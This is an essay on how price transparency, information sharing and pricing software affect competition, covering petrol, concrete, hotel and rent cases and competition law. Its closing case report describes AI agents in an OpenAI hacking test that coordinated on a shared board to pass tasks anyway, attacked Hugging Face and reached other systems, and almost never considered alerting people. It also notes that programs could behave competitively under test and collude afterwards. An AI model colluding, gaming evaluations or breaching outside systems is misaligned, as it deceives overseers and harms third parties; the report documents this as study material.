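Germany's petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time since September 2013, and phone apps pass the prices on to drivers. The stations learned little from this, because the big oil companies already made their stations check local competitors several times a day. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, therefore treated the rule as a change in what customers knew. They found that petrol prices fell by about 2.7 percent and diesel prices by about 1.8 percent, relative to prices at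 French stations. After about five months, the effects settled at between 1 and 2 percent.

The difference between the two fuels is a clue to how the rule worked. The same stations sell both, so the sellers' information can't explain the difference. Diesel drivers cover about twice as many kilometres a year, which gives them more reason to compare prices. App records suggest that they were already doing so before the rule, so fewer of them learned anything new from it.

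Montag and colleagues use a model in which informed drivers go to the cheapest station and the others pick one at random. If every driver would pay up to 1 above cost for a unit of fuel, the average markup drivers pay equals the share of them who are uninformed. When 40 percent are informed, the markup is 0.60. A campaign that reaches a random quarter of all drivers informs another 15 percent of drivers, and the markup falls to 0.45. If 80 percent were already informed, the same campaign would lower the markup only from 0.20 to 0.15.

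As this model suggests, prices fell further where local radio stations started announcing the cheapest petrol. The weakest part of the study is its data on prices before the rule, which drivers reported through an app. A comparison of official weekly prices with those in 26 other EU countries gave a similar result.

Public prices can help customers who don't compare them. Israel made supermarkets post all their prices online, and Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, found that prices then fell by 4 to 5 percent, mostly in premium chains. Shoppers seldom visited the comparison websites, but Ater and Rigbi explain that the media used the data for price surveys, which discount chains quoted in their advertisements. Shoppers could learn from an advertisement which chain was cheapest, and believe it because the chain hadn't produced the survey itself.

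Other studies of petrol markets, which Luco summarises, had mixed results. Signs on Italian motorways that listed nearby stations' prices cut margins by about 20 percent. In South Korea, two researchers studied how the effect of a price-disclosure scheme changed as smartphones spread. One found that markups rose slightly, and the other found that they fell.

### When one seller loses its view

In Australia, five chains that set prices at more than two thirds of the country's petrol stations shared those prices through a data company called Informed Sources. Each chain could see all the others' prices every 15 or 30 minutes, but drivers couldn't see the data. In 2014 the Australian competition authority brought a case against the company and the chains. It alleged that the chains used the service to propose price rises, watch who followed, and punish those who didn't.

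The case ended in a settlement in December 2015. Informed Sources agreed to sell its data to app developers and researchers, and one chain, Coles, agreed to leave the service the following April. Almost nothing changed in the apps available to drivers, so the settlement did not show what happens when customers get information that only sellers had before. Informed Sources also undermined Coles's departure by sending people to record prices at most Coles stations by hand each day. The other four chains could still see Coles's prices, but Coles had lost its detailed view of theirs.

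Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that prices in Melbourne then rose. Coles's margin increased by 5.9 cents a litre and its rivals' by 3.4 cents, or around half of what they had earned before.

The researchers argue that Coles's ignorance worked as a commitment device. In a simple example, two petrol stations stand at opposite ends of a road, and t measures how much drivers dislike travelling. If both stations set their prices at the same time, each charges t above cost. If one sets its price first and the other sees it before choosing, the first charges 1.5t above cost and the second 1.25t. The first station can't react quickly, so the second can count on its price staying high and needs to undercut it only a little. Both earn more than if they had set prices at the same time, but the second gains more.

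Coles behaved like the first station. Petrol prices in Melbourne jump every few weeks and then fall as stations undercut each other. Before the settlement, the chains kept cutting until their margins were close to zero. Afterwards, Coles started cutting later, changed its prices less often, and stopped cutting when its margin was about 5.5 cents. In surveys of fewer than 200 Melbourne drivers each, the share who usually bought from Coles fell from 44 percent in 2015 to 30 percent in 2017. Byrne and colleagues estimate that Coles's profits still rose by 4 percent, while its rivals' rose by 38 to 77 percent.

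Coles left the service in every city at once, so the study has no unaffected city for comparison. Coles's prices had also diverged from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract ended, and the researchers don't know why. But no merger or large change in costs happened at the same time, and the new pattern lasted through 2018.

In Keppo and colleagues' experiment with AI sellers, by contrast, hiding prices from one seller lowered the average price. That seller typically settled on a fairly low price, whereas Coles settled on a high one and its rivals raised theirs towards it. A seller that can't react is committed to whatever price it picks, so whether customers lose depends on how high that price is.

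### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017, when drivers there had been able to see live prices for almost four years. The software could learn from these public prices and use them to monitor every competitor constantly. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected margins.

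Stations don't announce that they use such software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. They tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified.

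Stations might adopt software just when local conditions are about to improve their margins anyway. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many of its brand's stations had adopted, since a head office may help pay for software at all its stations. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary for competition specialists, that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average.

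Assad and colleagues found that software raised margins only at stations with competitors nearby. If it had raised margins without weakening competition, for instance by predicting demand better, stations with no competitors nearby should have benefited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had.

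In markets where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Matching cuts immediately makes undercutting pointless. The language models Lee studied, by contrast, seldom responded to price cuts.

The data don't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If they did, the supplier might have passed information between them, as tenants allege landlords' software did in the RealPage case. If they didn't, fast reactions to public prices were enough by themselves. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to survey who uses which product.

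The German results also show that the benefits of open prices may not last. The public data that helped drivers in 2013 was later used by pricing software, which could track prices all day, while a driver checked an app before filling up. The OECD notes that regulators used to consider public information fairly safe partly because collecting it took so much work, and that automated tools now do this with almost no effort.

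### Does harm shrink when customers see the prices too?

| Market | Who learned something new | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Sellers, about secret discounts; builders could read the figures too | Prices up 15–20% |
| Chilean petrol | Stations everywhere; drivers mainly where they searched | Margins up 9% on average, down 4% in the richest areas |
| German petrol, 2013 | Mainly drivers | Prices down 1–3% |
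| Israeli supermarkets | Shoppers, largely through the media and advertisements | Prices down 4–5% |
| Australian petrol | Nobody; one chain lost its view of the others | Margins up 3.4–5.9 cents a litre |
| German petrol software | Nobody; stations reacted faster to prices already public | Margins up about 15% |

Customers did better where they acted on the price information, or where somebody acted on it for them. Access alone did little for Danish builders or for drivers in the poorer parts of Chile. The effect also depended on what sellers already knew. The OECD considers extra information riskiest in markets where rivals could see little before, as was the case for Danish concrete but not for German petrol.

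These comparisons span different countries and products, and a percentage change in a margin amounts to much less money than the same percentage change in a price. None of these studies covers a single market whose prices were first hidden, then visible only to sellers, then visible to everyone. The Australian settlement would have come closest if drivers had ever received the data.

### What carries over to AI systems

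Comparing prices would protect customers less against sellers that read each other's code. In the two-seller market, the threshold 1 − 0.6/m is at most 0.4. Petrol stations that sometimes missed a rival's price cut might fall below that threshold, but two programs that answer nearly every betrayal would exceed it, and their High price would survive even if every customer always chose the cheaper seller. Customers would need more sellers, since each extra seller raises the threshold.

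Published code would also be harder for customers to use than published prices. A driver can act on a list of prices but would learn nothing from a list of pricing programs, while a competitor's software might extract a great deal of information from it. Making code public could therefore repeat the Danish mistake unless customers had their own AI systems to interpret it. Shopping agents could at least compare prices with almost no effort, which would help where sellers still depend on watching each other's prices.

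Posted prices show what a rival has already done. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to reveal slightly more, because the authorities required them to report each price a day in advance. According to work that Luco cites, the stations took twelve years to learn to use this to coordinate. Byrne and colleagues report that the change eventually added about 3.5 cents a litre to their margins. A rival's code would reveal much more than the next day's price, since it shows how the rival would respond to any price. AI sellers also seem unlikely to need twelve years to coordinate, given how quickly the GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments reached high prices.

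Knowing a rival's plans may be enough to raise prices, even if nobody polices an agreement. The OECD describes a 2022 model by Joseph Harrington in which firms privately share prices, including list prices, and customers pay more without any monitoring or retaliation. Lack of trust stops rivals from simply telling each other their prices. Reading each other's code would solve that problem, as Danish invoices did, provided each seller could check that the code it read was the code its rival was running.

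Sellers of concrete and petrol can coordinate prices unusually easily. Their products are nearly identical, only a few sellers serve each customer, and new competitors seldom appear. The OECD lists all of these among the conditions that make shared information dangerous. AI systems that sell varied or custom-made services would find it harder to agree on a price from the same information, because a rival's price would be a poorer guide to their own.

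## How competition law treats rivals who share information

The Danish concrete makers broke no law by studying each other's prices, because the government had published them. Firms that privately swapped the same invoices today would risk heavy fines. Competition lawyers use the term "information exchange" when rivals share commercially sensitive facts, directly or through an intermediary. Courts have ruled on it for more than a century, and the same rules will probably apply to AI systems that read each other.

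In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids both agreements and "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Both laws let a firm watch its rivals and choose its own price. American courts treat agreements to fix prices as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever their effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits.

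### What American courts objected to

The hardwood producers in American Column (1921) sent their trade association copies of their orders, along with reports of their output and stocks. The association circulated the details to its 365 members, and its statistician urged them at regular meetings not to produce too much. The Supreme Court found an illegal agreement, although the members had never promised to charge any particular price. Four years later, in Maple Flooring, the Court allowed a flooring association to circulate average costs, freight charges and summaries of past sales. That association also made its figures public, and nobody proved that its members had discussed future prices.

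Container Corporation (1969) involved much less information. A maker of cardboard boxes would occasionally ask a rival what it had last charged a particular customer, and the rival usually answered because it expected the same favour in return. The firms had not agreed to follow each other's prices. The Supreme Court still ruled against them, because a few firms dominated the market, the boxes were nearly identical, and a firm that knew its rival's price tended to match it.

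In Gypsum (1978), makers of plasterboard had telephoned each other to check prices they had quoted to customers. The Supreme Court said that such exchanges are not illegal per se, and that their effect depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. In Todd v. Exxon (2001), the outsiders were employees, one of whom accused 14 oil companies of sharing salary data to hold down pay. An appeals court let the claim proceed after considering how recent and specific the data were and whether employees could see them too.

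The closest case to that of programs that read each other involved US airlines and was settled in 1994. The airlines published their fares through a shared computer system. An airline could post a fare rise that would take effect weeks later, see whether its rivals posted the same rise, and withdraw it if they did not. It could also threaten a rival by posting a cut on one of the rival's routes, with a code that linked the cut to a fare it wanted the rival to withdraw. The Justice Department treated these posted fares as offers and replies in a negotiation. Eight airlines settled and agreed to limits on announcing fares in advance, so no court ruled on that theory.

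A published program that charges High only if its rival's program does the same is also an offer, and the rival can accept it by installing a matching program. The airlines needed several rounds of posting to reach an understanding, but two firms using such programs could reach one in a single round.

### Europe and Korea: when the exchange itself is the offence

EU law can treat an exchange of information as a restriction "by object", which means the authorities don't have to prove it raised prices. In T-Mobile Netherlands (2009), five mobile operators met once and discussed cutting the fees they paid to dealers. The EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough, and that the information need not concern the prices consumers pay. It also presumed that a firm that stays in the market uses what it has learned from its rivals.

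In Banco BPN (2024), the Court went further and confirmed that exchanging confidential information can break the law by itself if it removes uncertainty about what rivals will do. Portugal's competition authority had fined 14 banks €225 million for exchanging, among other things, the interest margins they planned to charge on loans. The authority did not accuse the banks of agreeing on those margins, as the OECD explains. The Court's adviser called information "strategic" when it lets firms infer a rival's future conduct precisely enough.

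That definition fits Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about partial transparency. Under both, facts about a rival's software are harmless if they have no bearing on the price the rival will charge.

Rivals can be fined for sharing even prices that are on public display. Three Norwegian grocery groups let each other's "price hunters" record prices in their shops several times a day. The groups argued that anybody could see these prices. The Norwegian competition authority replied that a chain had little reason to cut a price if its rivals could match the cut within hours. It fined the groups 4.9 billion kroner, and a tribunal upheld the decision. In terms of the two-seller market, the price hunters had reduced L, the time in which a seller profits from undercutting, almost to zero.

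The Norwegian authority proved its case by showing effects, which can be difficult. In 2025 a Spanish court annulled a decision against cigarette makers that had received each other's daily sales figures through a wholesaler. The Spanish authority had not shown how the market would have developed without the figures, and some of the supposed effects continued after a firm lost access to them.

Korea changed its law to avoid some of these problems. Several cases had failed because courts wanted proof of an agreement on prices, beyond the exchange of information, according to the law firm Steptoe. An amendment in force since December 2021 makes an agreement to exchange information an offence if it unduly restricts competition. The first decision under it came in early 2026, when the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined four banks about 272 billion won ($192 million) for exchanging figures on how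 much they would lend against property. Bank staff had met in person and handed over printouts, and the Commission found no case in which a bank had refused to share its figures. The banks are challenging the decision in court.

The UK's competition authority has punished drug suppliers for exchanging prices and plans to enter a market, without alleging a wider cartel. It has since opened an inquiry into information sharing among hotels.

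### Applying the factors to code

In these cases, courts and authorities consider similar facts about the information and the market. The last column of the table shows what those facts would be for the two sellers if their pricing programs could read each other.

| Factor | Less worrying | More worrying | The two sellers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Old figures | Current figures | Current for as long as the program runs |
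| Detail | General trends | Individual prices or customers | Shows the response to every price a rival could charge |
| Aggregation | Totals for many firms | One firm's figures | One firm's own program |
| Public access | Customers can easily use it | Only rivals have it | Usually private |
| Future plans | Past sales | Intended prices | Shows what the seller will do next |
| Concentration | Many firms | Few firms | Two firms |

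Sharing code raises concern on every factor, and its effect may be worse than the table suggests. The boxmakers in *Container* learned what a rival had charged one customer, whereas a seller that reads its rival's program can work out how the rival would respond to a price cut that nobody has yet made. The factors should still be applied to code with some care, because courts developed them for prices and sales figures.

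The age of the information is the easiest factor to misjudge. American enforcers once treated data at least three months old as unlikely to cause concern, and EU guidelines from 2010 treated individual data older than a year as historic. The Americans dropped their rule in 2023, and the EU's guidelines from that year tie age to the market instead, for instance to how long contracts last and how often firms renegotiate. For code, age similarly depends on how often the owner replaces it. A copy of a program stays current for as long as the seller runs that version, which could be two years or less than a day.

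Aggregation gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose ten sellers give their programs to an intermediary, which tells each program only whether all ten are written to charge High if the answer is "yes" and Low if it is "no". This one-bit answer doesn't identify any seller. But if any seller installs a program that undercuts, the answer becomes "no" and the others all charge Low in the same round. In the simple market, each seller earns 1.6 when all charge High and 1 when all charge Low, so none gains by switching to a program that undercuts.

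Publishing the code would make it count as more accessible to the public, even if few customers could use it. But under the EU's 2023 guidelines, public announcements can sometimes form part of a concerted practice, particularly when they reveal future intentions that don't yet bind the firm to its customers.

A similarity signal, by contrast, could pass every test about the information itself. For example, sellers might each announce that they use the same company's pricing model. Such public announcements are common, and they contain no price and cover no customer, sale or plan. Yet they might be enough to raise prices, since several models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments cooperated simply because a prompt described them as similar to the other player. A court that looked for sensitive data would find very little. The adviser's test in Banco BPN would work better here because it depends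 on what a rival can infer.

### When software is the intermediary

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department accused it and several landlords of agreeing to share private data, such as data on signed leases and vacancies. It also accused them of agreeing to align their pricing by using the same software, which included rules that tended to push rents up. The parties settled, and according to Steptoe a court entered the final judgment in May 2026.

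The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) is stricter about how RealPage's software recommends rents than about how its models are trained. When recommending a rent, the software may not use rival landlords' private data of any age, with narrow exceptions. In training, RealPage may use private data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force. Three existing models may distinguish between states, but future models trained on private data may not use any area smaller than the whole country. Lawyers often summarise the settlement by its 12-month and statewide limits, which apply to training.

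The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the most common lease length is 12 months and that only about 7 percent of leases run longer. The age limit therefore reflects how landlords do business, much as the EU guidelines recommend. A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the government can extend this period by up to 18 months.

Two parts of the RealPage judgment matter especially for systems that read each other. First, it defines competitively sensitive information to include a landlord's pricing "formula, or strategy" and the settings it has chosen in the software, so RealPage can't avoid the restrictions by passing on a landlord's pricing rule instead of its rents. Second, it restricts shared logic even when that logic contains no private data. When a building has too little history of its own, RealPage may use an artificial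 curve to estimate how demand or supply responds to price, but it may not use the same curve for competing landlords in one metropolitan area. The OECD calls these two routes alignment through data and alignment through code, and reports that authorities think either could support a case.

The definitions, however, don't count information as private if the general public can easily obtain it. Under a later Justice Department decree, information also does not become private just because a third party sells it by subscription. A landlord that published its pricing program might therefore put it outside the restrictions on private data, although the ban on using software to align prices could still apply.

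In May 2026, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with Agri Stats, which sold weekly reports on prices, costs and output to competing meat processors. The settlement would require Agri Stats to stop issuing its sales reports, remove rankings and other marks that could identify a processor, and offer most of its remaining information to buyers on reasonable terms. Buyers could then see some of what their suppliers see, though the evidence from petrol stations suggests that they benefit only if they use the information.

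California has gone beyond settlements with a statute, AB 325, that took effect in January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" roughly as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The statute forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and it forbids coercing another person to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp believes the coercion clause would have changed the result of an earlier case about Las Vegas hotels. Two sellers that installed the same file, as CliqueBot requires, would seem to have a common algorithm, but sellers with separately written programs that read each other might argue that they don't.

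### Proving an agreement when nobody made a promise

Suppose the two sellers' programs read each other and both charge High, but nobody at either company has contacted the other. American courts won't infer an agreement from matching prices alone, because firms in a small market can raise prices by watching each other. The courts also look for "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense without coordination, or signs of an ordinary conspiracy.

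Two federal appeals courts have considered claims against hotels that used the same pricing software, Rainmaker, sold by Cendyn. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by guests of Las Vegas hotels. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025) explains that the guests had accused the hotels of conspiring with each other and, alternatively, had challenged each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn. Only the challenge to the licences remained when the court ruled. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

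In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit reversed a lower court's dismissal of a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed prices through Rainmaker's software. The guests who sued alleged that every hotel sent Rainmaker its private prices and occupancy figures, knew that its competitors did the same, and accepted the recommended price 90 percent of the time. They also alleged that occupancy fell by 8 percent between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by about 22 percent. Casino hotels have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms, since guests also gamble, so the judges saw the failure to cut prices as a sign of collusion.

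The judges borrowed a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who asked whether "a guy named Bob" could legally collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge. If it would be illegal for Bob, it is probably illegal for an algorithm too. The hotels objected that they had adopted the software over a span of 14 years, but the judges replied that the collusion could have begun later, as more competitors contributed data and the software improved.

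The Third Circuit decided only that the guests' allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue, and the guests still have to prove how Rainmaker works. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with each other, so what Steptoe calls a split between the courts is narrower than it looks. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* describes the Atlantic City ruling as the first by an appeals court to address directly what customers must allege about an algorithmic pricing conspiracy.

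Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus forming among courts that a claim can proceed if competitors gave private data to a software company that pooled it to recommend prices. Claims without such pooling tend to fail. When two sellers' programs read each other directly, there is no software company between them and no pooled data. If the sellers arranged private access to each other's code, customers could at least cite that arrangement as an agreement to exchange information. They would have much less evidence of an agreement if each seller published its code independently.

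In a market that lasts one round, the sellers' prices could be evidence that their decisions were linked. Courts often excuse a firm for not undercutting its rivals, since it may fear a later price war. That explanation fails when there is no later round, and in the original game a seller earns more at Low whatever its rival does. If both charged High, that would therefore suggest a link. But each seller could reply that its rival's program would have responded to any undercutting at once, so charging High was the most profitable choice it could make alone.

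#### Hovenkamp: look for what people agreed

Hovenkamp thinks existing law can handle many of these cases. The Sherman Act requires an agreement but doesn't specify who must agree with whom. If a software company collects sellers' data and sends back combined figures, it organises an information exchange, which may be legal. If it also gets each seller to commit to its recommended price, the sellers have joined a price-fixing conspiracy, even if they never speak to each other. So Hovenkamp thinks the Las Vegas decision was wrong.

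For Hovenkamp, liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do. This test works well when a company sells software as a way to avoid price wars. It works less well when two owners tell their AI systems only to maximise profit and the systems find the High price by reading each other. One reader raised almost this case in reply to him, asking whether the law could apply to agents that communicate and learn not to compete.

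European law has a similar difficulty deciding what a company knew. In Eturas (2016), an online booking system sent travel agencies a message that it would cap discounts at 3 percent. The Court of Justice held that agencies could be liable if they knew of the message and didn't publicly distance themselves from it. The cap alone did not prove that they knew. If an AI seller reads its rival's code and no employee does, a court would have to decide whether the company knew what its system had learned.

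#### Sethi: look at what the program does

In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Meher Sethi argues that courts should treat the use of a collusive pricing algorithm as an agreement even if nobody communicated. The law tolerates ordinary firms that raise prices by watching each other for two practical reasons. Courts can't easily tell such conduct from an innocent response to market conditions, and they can't stop it without setting prices themselves or hiding public ones. Sethi believes algorithms remove both obstacles, because experts can examine an algorithm and a court can order a firm to remove the collusive part.

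He proposes a different test for each of three situations. If programmers wrote the collusive rule, experts can look for it in the code. If separate systems learned to collude, experts can run them in a simulated market and see whether they reward high prices and punish low ones. If many firms use one supplier's software, economists can check whether average prices rise as more firms adopt it.

The remedy would work well against CliqueBot. A court could order both sellers to delete the instruction to charge High when the programs match. In a single round, the sellers would then have no way to hold each other to that price, and the court wouldn't have to set a price for them.

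Collusion would be harder to prove than Sethi expects when programs reason about each other. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds proof that the other program will, so it seems less likely to cooperate than CUPOD, yet two DUPOCs charge High and two CUPODs charge Low. Most of the computer scientists in Critch and colleagues' survey guessed wrong about DUPOC. An expert witness could read every line of such a program and still reach the wrong conclusion.

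Simulations can also mislead, because a system that recognises a test could compete during it and collude afterwards. An economist applying the test for shared software could miss a sudden jump, like the one in small German petrol markets, by looking for a steady rise with each new user. Even if the economist found a rise, they would still have to rule out other causes, such as better forecasts of demand.

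Sethi's approach still has an advantage over searching for promises, because it reaches sellers that publish their code independently, but American courts haven't adopted it. In a case about an Amazon pricing algorithm called Project Nessie, a federal court treated the algorithm as one firm's conduct. The court thought the Federal Trade Commission could challenge it only under a separate law on unfair competition, and only by showing that Amazon had an anticompetitive purpose.

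### The outsiders whom competition law leaves out

Competition law protects the customers of colluding sellers better than it protects other outsiders. In the United States, customers who prove price fixing can recover three times what they overpaid. In the two-seller market, customers overpay 1 on each of 8 units when both sellers charge High, so the sellers would owe 24 for a joint gain of 6. Those damages should deter sellers who expect to lose such a case at least one time in four. If code reading makes an agreement so hard to prove that the chance of losing falls below one in four, collusion is profitable. People who stopped buying because of the High price seldom recover anything, and they bear the other 1 of the customers' total loss of 9.

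The Sherman Act does not help a company whose own AI agents deceive it. The Supreme Court held in Copperweld (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they are really one business. The same reasoning applies when a company's own maker and checker agents hide faults from it. If the checker had instead made a secret deal with a supplier's agent, the company might be able to use fraud or bribery law. Those laws usually require proof of what a person knew or intended, which is hard to establish about software.

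Outsiders can also lose when nobody restrains competition. The two towns whose charitable funds gave to climate work instead of street cleaning would have no claim under competition law, since the funds weren't competing. Renters might not have one either against a landlord that used its own records to predict more accurately what each would pay. And if AI systems made an agreement that gave them control over people's future, a fine for reducing competition would leave most of the harm unaddressed.

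The law can overlook benefits to outsiders too. Suppose two manufacturers' systems agree to sell only a cleaner product at a higher price, and people living near the factories breathe better air. The OECD reports that the EU mainly counts benefits to the customers who pay the higher price, while guidance in the Netherlands, Austria and some other countries is more open to wider environmental gains. Under a strict approach, the neighbours' cleaner air might not be enough to make the agreement legal. Similarly, an agreement to sell a dirtier product would not breach competition law because it harmed the neighbours, if it did not restrict competition.

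## Two case reports: OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, and trading programs on public blockchains

Competition law deals mainly with firms that sell things, but in two recent cases software harmed outsiders in other ways. One involved AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The other involves trading programs on public blockchains, where anyone can read a program's code and a program can commit itself to future actions.

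### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to work alone and break into a target program through one particular weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, mostly about ways to pass anyway. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

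*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also reached both the systems of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service.

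OpenAI was a victim too, since the agents were meant to serve the company but worked together to get unearned scores from it. Their behavior is collusion as defined here, although people dispute the word.

#### What the agents could see of each other

The agents first noticed traces of each other's activity in a software store they all used. They then read and wrote messages on a shared board that one of them had set up there. From these messages they learned about other agents' tasks, remaining computing budgets and discoveries. Agents found each other this way more than once. Fortune (2026) reports that agents had left each other notes during training in May. OpenAI erased an earlier set of messages on 6 July, and by the end of 8 July new agents had started two separate boards.

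The agents could not read each other's code or private reasoning, and they had little proof of who had written a message or whether it was true. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. Only about 19 had published a key by 13 July, and at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

But the agents were very alike. About 95 percent were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype. Each could perhaps have predicted the others by asking what it would do. Wijk and colleagues sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack, but had no category for this kind of reasoning. They tagged 97 as wanting access to the scoring system or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

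Unverified messages were enough because the agents, unlike the two sellers, had little reason to deceive each other. An agent that found a general way to pass the test lost nothing by sharing it, and the others could try it themselves.

#### How they divided the work

The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor became a leading coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. During the attack on Hugging Face, other coordinators assigned agents to separate "lanes".

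Agents could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. One veto protected an outsider. An agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea.

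#### Why some accepted a cost

Some agents tried experiments that could end their own run or ruin their chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. The coordinator had recruiters look for volunteers with little budget left. Many volunteers believed they would fail anyway. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its result "saves hundreds".

Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of passing, and could give it up to raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each. If it cares only about its own task, it should refuse. If it counts every agent's success equally, it should accept, because the group loses 0.05 expected passes and gains 3. Fear of retaliation can't explain why agents accepted, since others can't punish or reward an agent after its run is over. One researcher suggested that agents might have behaved this way because they were trained to collaborate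 in certain settings, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this. Some agents did put themselves first, including one that had invented one of these experiments and cancelled its own at the last minute because it might have lost its score.

Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the others, the chance of no reports would be about 6 in a million. So either each agent's chance was far below 1 percent, or their choices were closely linked, as one might expect of copies. Some agents also saw no easy way to reach anyone.

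#### How much the board mattered

About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The share then rose quickly to over 90 percent. Wijk and colleagues believe the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

They could not test this by running the same agents without a board, because they had no access to the main model. They spent six days at OpenAI, used data that OpenAI supplied, and let it remove confidential details. They could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages, so the data seem fairly complete. But they relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack.

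### Trading programs on public blockchains

A public blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. People can store programs on it that anyone can inspect and that run as written, which is close to what the theory of program games assumes. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) made an early link between blockchains and cooperative AI in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. They argued that blockchains are a good place to test whether agents' commitments withstand abuse, because people there can gain millions or even billions of dollars by abusing them.

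Sun and colleagues note that the ability to simulate others encourages cooperation but also gives an advantage to those who can do it. They warn mainly about whoever puts the commitments in order. A blockchain's operators collect pending transactions and decide their sequence, so an operator can see what others are about to do, calculate the result, and insert a transaction of its own.

#### What ordinary traders lose

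A trading program that sees a pending purchase can exploit it with a "sandwich attack". It buys the same token first, which pushes up the price, and sells right after the victim's purchase. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes an attack from May 2025 in which a trader spent 0.83 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and received about 157 million tokens instead of about 167 million. The attacking program made about $128 before fees.

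Many traders now use channels or blockchains that are meant to protect their orders. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues counted attacks on these orders over the three years to June 2026 in *No Place to Hide* (2026). The attacking programs' profit before fees is a rough guide to what traders lost.

| Blockchain | Who can see a protected order in advance | Attacks | Profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
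| Solana | The next few operators | 28.0 million | $383.4 million |
| Tron | Everyone, but operators should process orders as they arrive | 38,567 | $901,069 |
| Ethereum | Operators and, in some channels, selected trading firms | 30,607 | $622,358 |
| Base | One operator | 1,889 | $3,031 |
| Arbitrum | One operator | None found | None |
| Monad (since November 2025) | The next few operators | None found | None |

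On Ethereum, programs also made 1.79 million attacks on orders that anyone could see, with a median profit of around $10.

Traders can lose more than the programs gain. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) estimates that 2,932 attacks on private Ethereum orders in late 2024 cost victims $409,236 and earned the attackers $293,786 in profit. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer attacks, and think gaps in the data made some public orders look private.

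Public dashboards can greatly exaggerate users' losses. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a 2026 post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, examined one month of reported attacks on Ethereum. Three trades in almost worthless tokens accounted for 78 percent of the reported losses. Correcting the loss figures for those trades lowered the average loss per attacked trade from about $98 to $22.

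#### Harm from being visible

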